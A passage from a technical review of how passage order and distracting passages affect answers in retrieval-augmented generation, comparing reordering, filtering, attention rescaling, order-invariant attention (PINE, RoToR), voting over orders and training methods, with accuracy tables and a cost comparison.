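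In their data, the order fitted to relevance scored an average of 1.0 point higher than the retriever's order over all 14 combinations of generator, pipeline and list length, and was ahead in 12 of them. Its average lead over a random shuffle was only 0.2 points, so shuffling alone achieved most of that gain. The 14 combinations use the same questions and so aren't independent evidence, but they suggest that the retriever's order is a slightly poor fit for these generators.

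### Why other studies report larger effects

Several studies seem to contradict this result, but differences in what the studies compared and measured explain much of the disagreement. Jin and colleagues found consistent gains from the both-ends layout when the list was long, and other researchers report that changing the order often changes the answer.

Jin and colleagues compared their layout only with the retriever's order. Their prompts put the question after the passages, as Cuconasu and colleagues' prompts do, so the retriever's order places the lowest-ranked passage next to the question. A random shuffle would usually put a better passage there. Jin and colleagues didn't test one, so it is unclear how much of the gain depended on relevance scores.

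The retriever's order seems to be a stronger baseline when the prompt begins with the question. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Stable-RAG*, used this prompt order with Llama 3 8B and the top five passages. Shuffling the passages lowered accuracy by 0.3 to 5.7 points across all seven trained or modified versions of the model and all three datasets. Liu, Gu and colleagues, whose prompts also begin with the question, found that no shuffled order reliably beat the ranked order in either of their two tests on questions about images. The question's position would explain why shuffling looks harmless in one experiment and harmful in another, but no study has isolated it as the cause.

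*ReFilter* (2026) likewise reports that shuffling lowers the accuracy of standard RAG. *A Single Pass Captures the Gain of Document Assessment in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) reports that shuffling lowered accuracy by an average of 1.4 points across five models (95% confidence interval 0.2 to 2.6) for a baseline that doesn't assess its passages. The shuffle also changed which passages the baseline sent to the generator, so order may account for only part of the loss.

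The number of passages could matter too. Jin and colleagues found clear gains only when the number of passages was large, and a list of five or ten has few middle passages for a model to neglect. In Cuconasu and colleagues' data, the relevance-fitted order beat shuffling by an average of 0.2 points with five passages and 0.3 with ten, which isn't a meaningful increase. They stopped at ten because longer lists added few relevant passages, especially after reranking. The two findings are compatible if order starts to matter mainly when the list is already longer than it should be.

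#### Average accuracy and stability

Zhang and colleagues fixed the relevant passage in one slot and varied the order of the other four. With the relevant passage in slot 1, Llama 3 8B gave a wrong answer in at least one order on 50.8% of 1,000 questions. With it in slot 5, the share was 84.4%. These shares describe the stability of individual answers, not average accuracy, and may include questions that the model gets wrong in every order.

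Searching for the worst order will also find rare failures. Four passages have 24 possible orders. If each order independently had a 5% chance of producing a wrong answer, the model would be right 95% of the time on average, yet 71% of the questions would have at least one order that fails. Real orders aren't independent, but the example shows how a high worst-order failure rate can accompany a small change in average accuracy.

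*MAIN-RAG* (2025) reports a wide spread of the same sort. Across ten shuffles of the passages at each of several noise levels, the best shuffle did far better than the worst, though part of this spread is due to chance.

The current version of Cao and colleagues' robustness study tests 11 models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on 1,891 questions and claims from five datasets. Each prompt has 5 to 100 passages, in the retriever's order, reversed or reranked. All the models scored above 75% on the order measure described earlier. If every answer were either right or wrong, a score of 75% would mean order changed whether the answer was right for about 27% of questions.

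Part of that variation has nothing to do with order. Cao and colleagues ran each configuration once, and they note that commercial models can give different outputs to the same prompt even at the most predictable setting. The score also averages over all list lengths, so it can't show whether order matters more with 100 passages than with five.

For each question, they also kept the best answer a model had given with the passages in any tested order and any number of passages up to the current one. This raised performance by up to 8 points for GPT-5 and 15 for Qwen3 4B. The models can therefore produce more correct answers from the same search results, but picking out those answers requires the answer key, and some of the gain comes from changing the number of passages.

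A company that shows customers an answer to the same question every day may care if the answer changes when the search index moves two passages. Reordering the passages by relevance doesn't solve this problem, because a small change in the relevance scores can still change the order.

#### Different generators

In *Rank4Gen*, Fan, Chu and colleagues (2026) argue that the best passage order depends on the generator. They retrieved five passages per question and gave generators only the relevant ones, in every possible order, and answer quality varied substantially. They also tried six layouts that mixed relevant passages with distractors, for instance with the relevant ones all at the start, all at the end or alternating with the distractors.

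They then built a training set of 141,531 questions. For each question, seven generators answered from about 13 ordered selections of passages, and a judge model ranked the answers. The largest differences were between generators, and layout had a smaller effect. The differences between generators may mostly reflect how often each one answers correctly, so they alone aren't evidence that different generators work best with different passage orders.

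Fan and colleagues trained a ranker to choose and order passages for a named generator. They compared it with a ranker built on the same model but trained only to select relevant passages. On five datasets, the new ranker raised the average F1 score by 1.1 to 2.1 points for the four generators in the main comparison. Across all seven generators in the full results, the average gain was 0.5 points, and the score fell by 5.0 points with gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI. Because the new ranker selects and orders passages at the same time, the experiment can't show how much of any gain came from order.

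#### Questions with longer answers

Cuconasu and colleagues tested only factoid questions, which ask for a single fact, and they acknowledge this limitation. One relevant passage is enough to answer such a question, and a strong pipeline often returns several, so the generator has more than one chance to find the answer wherever the passages are. Questions that require linking several facts lack this redundancy. Fan and colleagues included many of these questions, which could be one reason they saw larger effects.

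Cao and colleagues found the lowest robustness on WixQA, a set of customer-support questions with long answers. Their overall measure combines the effects of passage order, adding passages, and using retrieval at all, and the wording of long answers varies between runs. The result is a reason to test order separately on such questions, but it doesn't show that a particular order would improve the answers.

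Reasoning may also hide some sensitivity. When Cao and colleagues turned off or minimised the models' reasoning, the overall robustness of the Qwen and GPT models fell markedly, even on questions that a single passage can answer. A team that disables a model's reasoning to save time shouldn't rely on robustness figures measured with it on.

### Removing distractors before choosing an order

A rough estimate from Cuconasu and colleagues' figures suggests that removing every distractor would help more than reordering passages. With the strongest pipeline, 53% of the questions had a hard distractor among the top five passages, and one such distractor lowered Qwen's score by about 6.8 points on average over the positions tested. Perfect removal would therefore add about 0.53 × 6.8, or 3.6 points, while the order fitted to relevance gained 0.7 points over shuffling. The estimate assumes that each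 affected list has one hard distractor and one relevant passage, and a real filter would miss some distractors and discard some relevant passages.

A team with labelled questions can measure this limit by running the generator on the retrieved passages, then using the labels to remove the hard distractors and running it again. If removing them raises accuracy much more than the oracle order did in the order test, the team should work on filtering first.

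The simplest way to filter out distractors is to pass fewer passages to the generator. When a reranker has already put most of the relevant passages in the top five, the next five add mainly distractors. Fan and colleagues trained one ranker to score each passage separately and passed its top ten to the generator. They trained another on the same questions to return only relevant passages. The second ranker gave a higher average F1 score for all seven generators, by 0.4 to 12.6 points. The first ranker might also achieve part of this gain with fewer than ten passages, but the comparison doesn't include that setting.

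Removing low-scoring passages is easy but mostly eliminates weak distractors, since hard distractors score well and are more difficult to detect. *MAIN-RAG* prompts a model to judge each passage's relevance and filters by the difference between the log-probabilities of "Yes" and "No". The 2007 passage about One Piece could easily pass such a filter, since all seven models tested by Amiraz and colleagues were ready to answer from it.

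The distracting effect has the same limitation in practice. Amiraz and colleagues computed it only for passages they already knew to be irrelevant. If a passage is unlabelled, a high probability that the generator will answer could mean that the passage is a hard distractor or that it contains the answer. A low probability is more informative, because it identifies passages the generator probably won't use.

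*CAR* (2026) adjusts an existing ranking using the generator's answers. It compares how much those answers agree with each other in meaning when a passage is included and when it is left out, and changes the ranking only where this evidence supports a change. This can identify passages that leave the generator uncertain, but it is less clear whether the method would catch a passage that makes the generator consistently wrong, as the 2007 date might.

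Comparing the answers that different passages support is a more direct check. The generator answers the question from each of the top few passages separately, and a program looks for disagreement. If one passage leads to 2005 and another to 2007, the generator can be given both passages in a second prompt and asked which date refers to the first broadcast. This takes an extra call for each passage, so it suits systems where a wrong answer has serious consequences.

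Training can also make the generator harder to mislead. Amiraz and colleagues fine-tuned two Llama models on 800 questions with five passages each, choosing the most distracting passages they could find or generate. Half of the prompts included a relevant passage. On TriviaQA, the 3-billion-parameter model reached 74.5% accuracy, compared with 67.6% after training on ordinary search results. Most of the gain came from questions for which no passage contained the answer, where accuracy rose from 36.9% to 54.1% because the model relied more on its internal knowledge. On Natural Questions, however, the 8-billion-parameter model did worse when the prompt included a relevant passage, scoring 59.8%, compared with 62.4% after the ordinary training.

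## Methods that make the generator less sensitive to order

Reordering works around the generator's positional bias without removing it. Hsieh and colleagues object that reordering therefore doesn't improve the model's ability to use its prompt. Other methods change the generator, or how it processes the prompt, so that its answer depends less on where each passage appears.

### Rescaling attention during generation

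Hsieh and colleagues' own alternative uses calibrated attention, their relevance score with the slot's bias subtracted, to correct the model's attention while it writes the answer. They first convert the scores into shares:

α<sub>k</sub> = exp(rel<sub>k</sub>/t) / Σ exp(rel<sub>j</sub>/t),

where rel<sub>k</sub> is the calibrated attention of the passage in slot k, and a smaller t gives the best passages a larger share. They then multiply the attention weight of every token in that passage by

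C × α<sub>k</sub> / Attn<sub>k</sub>,

where Attn<sub>k</sub> is the passage's average attention before the change and C keeps the total attention to the passages constant. Dividing by Attn<sub>k</sub> removes the passage's original share, including what it owed to its slot, and α<sub>k</sub> replaces it with a share based on relevance. Tokens within a passage keep their relative weights.

In the earlier invented example, the article on Maria Goeppert Mayer, the list of laureates and the article "Scientist" had raw attention of 9, 6 and 7, and calibrated attention of 1.5, 4.5 and 0.5. If the passages are equally long and t is 2, their new shares of the total raw attention of 22 are 16%, 74% and 10%. Their attention becomes 3.6, 16.2 and 2.2, so the list of laureates gets the most attention without moving from slot 2.

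Hsieh and colleagues used t = 0.00005, which suits the tiny weights in a real prompt. They changed only the last 16 of the models' 32 layers, because changes in early layers could make the output unstable. The table shows accuracy on Natural Questions with 20 passages.

| Generator | Relevant passage in slot 1 | Slot 10 | Slot 20 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna | 71.9% | 47.3% | 50.7% | 56.6% |
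| Vicuna, rescaled | 66.4% | 56.2% | 51.8% | 58.1% |
| Tulu | 56.9% | 35.3% | 46.6% | 46.3% |
| Tulu, rescaled | 57.2% | 43.1% | 61.5% | 53.9% |

Rescaling added 8 to 9 points when the relevant passage was in the middle of the prompt, but it didn't remove the bias. Vicuna's best and worst slots still differed by almost 15 points, and Tulu's by 18, with the last slot now the best. Vicuna also lost 5.5 points when the relevant passage was in slot 1.

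Rescaling can be combined with reordering. For Vicuna on this test, ordering the passages by query likelihood gave 59.9%, and adding rescaling raised this to 62.2%. Adding rescaling improved the score in all eight combinations of dataset, generator and list length, by 0.3 to 4.9 points. Using both methods was not always best, although Hsieh and colleagues write that it consistently is. In their table, attention sorting reached 62.9% for Vicuna on this test, and Tulu scored 53.9% with rescaling alone, compared with 47.3% with both methods. Reordering may have hurt Tulu because it puts the top passage first, whereas rescaled Tulu did best with the relevant passage last.

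Rescaling helps more when the ranking is weak. By the earlier break-even calculation, it helps Vicuna only if reordering puts the relevant passage in slot 1 for less than about 62% of questions. At query likelihood's implied rate of 51%, the predicted accuracy with rescaling is 61.4%, close to the measured 62.2%.

*Position Bias Correction is Insufficient for One-Pass Attention Sorting* (2026) tries to estimate position bias for attention sorting without the extra run that calibration needs for each slot. Most passages in a prompt draw little attention, and the differences in attention among them mainly reflect their slots, so they can be used to estimate the bias curve without a dummy passage. The aim was to replace repeated sorting with a single sort, but according to the paper's title, the correction is insufficient.

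Other work tests calibration outside text generators. *Attention Calibration for Position-Fair Dense Retrieval* (2026) applies it to embedding models, whose positional bias can lower a passage's rank before the generator receives it. *The Cost of Context* (2026) finds that in models that take images and text as input, existing calibration methods don't sufficiently even out the biased attention to text or restore attention to the image.

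### Attention that ignores the order of the passages

PINE, the method that Wang, Zhang and colleagues proposed in *Eliminating Position Bias of Language Models*, aims to produce the same answer for every order of the passages. It needs no training and makes two changes to attention:

- Each passage can attend to all the others, not just to earlier ones. Within a passage, tokens still attend only to earlier tokens, which preserves the order of the words.
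- The model assigns new position numbers. When it processes a passage, it treats that passage as the last one and puts the others before it, with the most important nearest. It measures importance by attention computed without position encodings and averaged over each passage's length. Tokens after the passages, including the answer, rank all the passages in the same way.

Neither change uses the order of the passages in the prompt. If a layer's input doesn't depend on that order, its output doesn't either, and the same is true of every later layer and the final answer.

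PINE therefore still sorts the passages, but by the model's own attention and separately in every layer and head. Reversing this ranking, so that the most important passages were farthest away, made the answers worse.

With Llama 3 70B, PINE scored 1.2 points above the ordinary model's average with 10 passages and 2.0 points below it with 20. Wang, Zhang and colleagues suspect that the importance scores become less accurate in longer lists. PINE's main benefit is that no slot is worse than another, but it took about eight times as long as the ordinary model to process 20 passages. The code was not optimised, so it could be made faster.

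Yoon, Ahn and colleagues (2025), in *RoToR*, identify two further problems with PINE. Its position numbers change from token to token and layer to layer, which never happens in training. Its importance scores are also so close together that the usual 16-bit number format can't always distinguish them. With 30 passages, only 17.3 of the scores were distinct on average. The original order can then break the ties, so PINE isn't fully independent of order in practice.

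RoToR uses one order for the whole prompt, such as alphabetical order, and rotates it so that the passage being processed comes last. With passages A to E, the model processes passage B as if the order were C, D, E, A, B, and passage D as if it were E, A, B, C, D. The order is always A to E for the question and the answer. Alphabetical order depends only on the texts, so the retriever's order can't affect the result unless two passages are identical. RoToR took 43% less time than PINE with 30 passages.

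The table shows accuracy on Natural Questions with 20 passages. The averages cover five positions of the relevant passage. In the last column, RoToR takes its fixed order from the reranker monoT5 instead of sorting the passages alphabetically.

| Generator | Ordinary, slot 1 | Ordinary, average | PINE | RoToR, alphabetical | RoToR, monoT5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 54.8% | 52.7% | 55.7% | 60.0% | 61.1% |
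| Qwen1.5 4B | 59.5% | 50.1% | 48.4% | 49.8% | 52.2% |
| Qwen1.5 7B | 72.5% | 60.3% | 59.1% | 62.8% | 65.1% |

Llama did better with RoToR than the ordinary model did with the relevant passage in any slot, so removing the bias can't account for the whole gain. Letting the passages attend to one another may also have helped. The Qwen models have a strong bias toward slot 1, and a good ranking would help them more than RoToR. The ordinary 7B Qwen model averaged 57.2% over the other four slots, so it would beat alphabetical RoToR if a ranker put the relevant passage first on more than about 37% of questions. To beat RoToR with monoT5's order, the ranker would have to do so on about 52%.

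An older method, Parallel Context Windows, makes the answer independent of order by preventing the passages from attending to one another and numbering the positions in each passage from the same starting point. In Yoon and colleagues' test with 20 passages, it reduced Llama's accuracy to about 4%.

### Running the generator on several orders

A team can also leave the model unchanged and run it on many orders of the same passages. The simplest version, self-consistency, generates an answer for each order and keeps the most frequent one. Lee and colleagues tested this in *Inference Scaling for Bridging Retrieval and Augmented Generation*, using Llama 3 8B and 30 random orders per question. On MS MARCO, self-consistency scored 38.5 on ROUGE-L, slightly above the 37.8 scored with the passages in Bing's order.

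Their own method, Mixture-of-Intervention, uses the runs to estimate how useful each passage is, then reorders the passages and generates a single answer. For each order i, the program computes a score s<sub>i</sub> from the probability that the model assigns to the passages and the question. It then looks for slot weights a<sub>j</sub> and passage utilities u that reproduce these scores as closely as possible:

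s<sub>i</sub> ≈ Σ a<sub>j</sub> × u<sub>i,j</sub>,

where u<sub>i,j</sub> is the utility of the passage that order i puts in slot j. Suppose the weights of two slots are 0.7 and 0.3, and passages A and B have utilities of 10 and 4. The order A, B then scores 8.2 and the order B, A scores 5.8. With N passages there are 2N unknowns, so Lee and colleagues used 3N random orders to have enough equations. Finally, they sorted the passages by utility, with the most useful first.

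| Order or method | MS MARCO, ROUGE-L | HotpotQA, exact answers | CRAG, GPT-4's grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random orders, average | 35.9 | 48.5% | 51.9 |
| Voting over 30 orders | 38.5 | 51.7% | 54.4 |
| Mixture-of-Intervention | 44.3 | 55.7% | 59.2 |

On MS MARCO, Mixture-of-Intervention ranked the relevant passage lower on average than RankGPT did, but its order led to much better answers. The HotpotQA test probably had only 203 questions, so the four-point lead over voting there amounts to about eight answers.

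The method reorders passages with a computationally intensive scorer, so it still depends on a ranking, though one fitted to the generator. Ten passages require 30 scoring runs, which can run in parallel. Lee and colleagues reduced the computation by more than 90% by using only rotations of the retriever's order and shortening each list, but this kept only about half of the gain over random orders. Training a smaller model to imitate the generator's scores worked better, keeping roughly 70% of the gain in exact answers on HotpotQA with about 40% of the computation.

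### Training with evidence in every position

Training methods do the extra computation before the system is deployed. In *Make Your LLM Fully Utilize the Context*, An, Ma and colleagues (2024) argue that ordinary training data biases models toward information at the start or end of the context. They had GPT-4-Turbo write questions about 128-token segments of text, then placed those segments at random positions among others in contexts of 4,000 to 32,000 tokens. The training set contained 1.1 million long examples whose answers required one segment and 300,000 whose answers required several, as well as short and general examples to preserve other skills.

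The resulting model, FILM-7B, was trained from a version of Mistral 7B in about 300 GPU-days. In three lookup tasks with 32,000 tokens, the average gap in performance between positions fell from 56.2 to 13.9 points, and the average score rose from 47.3 to 85.9. The F1 score on questions about books and film scripts also rose, from 23.5 to 26.9. The score on a test of general knowledge hardly changed.

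Pos2Distill, which Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2025) introduce in *Position Bias Mitigates Position Bias*, requires much less training. They first have the model answer with the relevant passage in slot 1, where it performs best. They then move the passage elsewhere and train the model to assign the same probabilities to that answer, with more weight on the slots where this is hardest. A second term in the training objective protects performance in slot 1. Training on only 250 examples raised Mistral 7B's performance on Natural Questions by 6.7%.

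| Slot of the relevant passage | 1 | 5 | 10 | 15 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 72.5% | 62.3% | 60.7% | 63.9% | 64.9% |
| After Pos2Distill | 70.5% | 70.7% | 71.3% | 71.9% | 73.3% |

After the full training, the model averaged 71.5% over the five slots, almost as much as the original model with perfect placement. Perfect placement would have gained 7.6 points over an arbitrary order before training but only 1.8 afterwards, so reordering can add little once the model is trained.

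Pos2Distill's gain is smaller on ordinary search results. In *Stable-RAG*, Zhang and colleagues compared several training methods on three datasets, using the top five passages from each of two retrievers. Pos2Distill raised average accuracy by 1.6 points for Llama 3 8B and 0.4 points for Qwen3 8B. A list of five has few positions for the model to neglect, and the retriever doesn't always find a relevant passage.

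Stable-RAG trains the model to give consistent answers across all 120 orders of five passages. Generating 120 answers per question would be slow, so for each order it records the model's internal state just before answering, then groups similar states and generates one answer per group. If some orders lead to a correct answer and others to a wrong one, it trains the model to prefer the most common correct answer to the most common wrong one. If every order leads to a wrong answer and no passage contains the correct one, it trains the model to reply "I don't know".

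This raised average accuracy by 6.7 points for Llama 3 8B and 2.2 points for Qwen3 8B. The training also teaches the model the correct answers to questions it got wrong in every order despite having a relevant passage, so not all of the gain comes from consistency.

To make generators more robust to distractors, Jin and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma 2 9B, Mistral Nemo 12B and Gemini 1.0 Pro to answer from lists of retrieved passages that included distractors. On datasets not used for training, the tuned models did better than the ordinary chat versions, and their accuracy generally changed less as the lists grew. The table shows how the amount of training affected Gemma's accuracy on Natural Questions.

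| Passages in the prompt | 5,000 examples | 50,000 examples | 200,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 59.4% | 60.6% | 62.8% |
| 20 | 59.1% | 60.8% | 62.9% |
| 40 | 55.8% | 58.6% | 59.8% |

Even with 200,000 training examples, accuracy was lower with 40 passages than with 10, so a short list still helped. Training on results from two retrievers worked better than training on results from one, including when the test used a third. Different retrievers return different distractors, so a team that changes its retriever may have to repeat the training.

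Jin and colleagues improved accuracy further by training the model to explain which passages are relevant before answering. When asked which film features the Dawes Tomes Mousley Grubbs Fidelity Fiduciary Bank, the ordinary Gemma model answered "Fidelity Fiduciary Bank", the title of a song mentioned in two of the retrieved passages. The model trained to explain its choice cited those passages and correctly answered "Mary Poppins". Generating the explanation makes each answer slower.

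*ReFilter* adds a trained filter that weights individual tokens of the retrieved passages by relevance. Shuffling the passages hardly reduced its accuracy with any of the generators tested.

### When the order is useful information

A generator that ignores passage order cannot use a good ranking as evidence of relevance. To test this effect, *CORD* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) fine-tuned Phi-3 3B, a small open model, and penalised it when the probabilities it assigned to the correct answer's tokens differed between the given passage order and a shuffled one.

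On a synthetic dataset whose order carried no useful information, this consistency training raised the F1 score from 56.52 to 57.87. On MS MARCO, where Bing had ranked the passages, it lowered ROUGE-L from 41.34, the score without fine-tuning, to 36.87. Lee and colleagues explain that shuffling Bing's results made the correct answer much less probable, so the penalty pulled the model's good predictions towards its worse ones.

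The harm came from the penalty, which forced the model's predictions on the original and shuffled lists to match, rather than from the shuffled examples. When the researchers trained the model on both sets of lists without the penalty, it scored 44.52 on MS MARCO, compared with 41.81 after training on the original lists alone.

CORD keeps the penalty but limits the shuffling. It makes one version of the list with only the lower-ranked half shuffled and another with everything shuffled. For each question, it compares the original order with whichever version gives the correct answer the higher probability, so a useful ranking usually keeps its top half intact.

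| Training | MS MARCO | HotpotQA | Natural Questions | Synthetic dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.34 | 42.86 | 52.18 | 56.52 |
| Original and shuffled lists, no penalty | 44.52 | 58.62 | 55.60 | 56.25 |
| CORD | 44.74 | 63.55 | 58.55 | 58.71 |

CORD scored highest on all four datasets, but on MS MARCO it beat the simpler training by only 0.2 points, and GPT-4 graded the two equally. The evidence for preserving the ranking is therefore stronger than the evidence for CORD's way of preserving it. All the results come from one small model.

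RoToR's results also suggest that rank order is useful, since monoT5's order gave better average results than alphabetical order for all three generators. Order can carry other information too. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test in which some questions end with options such as "None of the above", RoToR lowered Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy from 68.3% to 63.2%. Yoon and colleagues recovered the loss by running the ordinary model and RoToR and usually keeping the more confident answer. The same problem could arise with consecutive passages from one document or with dated records.

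### Access, cost and dependence on the ranking

The methods differ from reordering in what a team must be able to change and in when it pays for the extra computation.

| Method | Access to the generator | Extra computation per question | Dependence on a ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reordering with a separate scorer | Text only | Scoring the passages | High |
| Attention rescaling | Internal attention | About one run per slot | Uses the model's own scores |
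| PINE | Internal attention | About 8 times the normal time with 20 passages | Ranks passages internally |
| RoToR | Internal attention | Less than PINE | None with alphabetical order |
| Voting over orders | Text only | One answer per order, 30 in the test | None |
| Mixture-of-Intervention | Probabilities of the prompt's text | 30 scoring runs for ten passages | High, but fits its own ranking |
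| Training | Weights, or a provider's fine-tuning service | None, unless the model also writes explanations | Low; CORD preserves a useful ranking |

With a closed commercial model, reordering and voting are usually the only options, and reordering with a small cross-encoder costs far less than generating 30 answers to vote on. A team that runs its own model and answers many questions can spread the cost of training over them. Pos2Distill needs few training examples, but the team has to repeat the training whenever it changes the generator, whereas a separate reranker still works with the new one.

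A layout chosen for the original model may not suit the modified one, so a team that adopts one of these methods should repeat the rotation test. AttnRank, Yi and colleagues' method, relies on the generator's positional bias, so it can help little once training has removed that bias.
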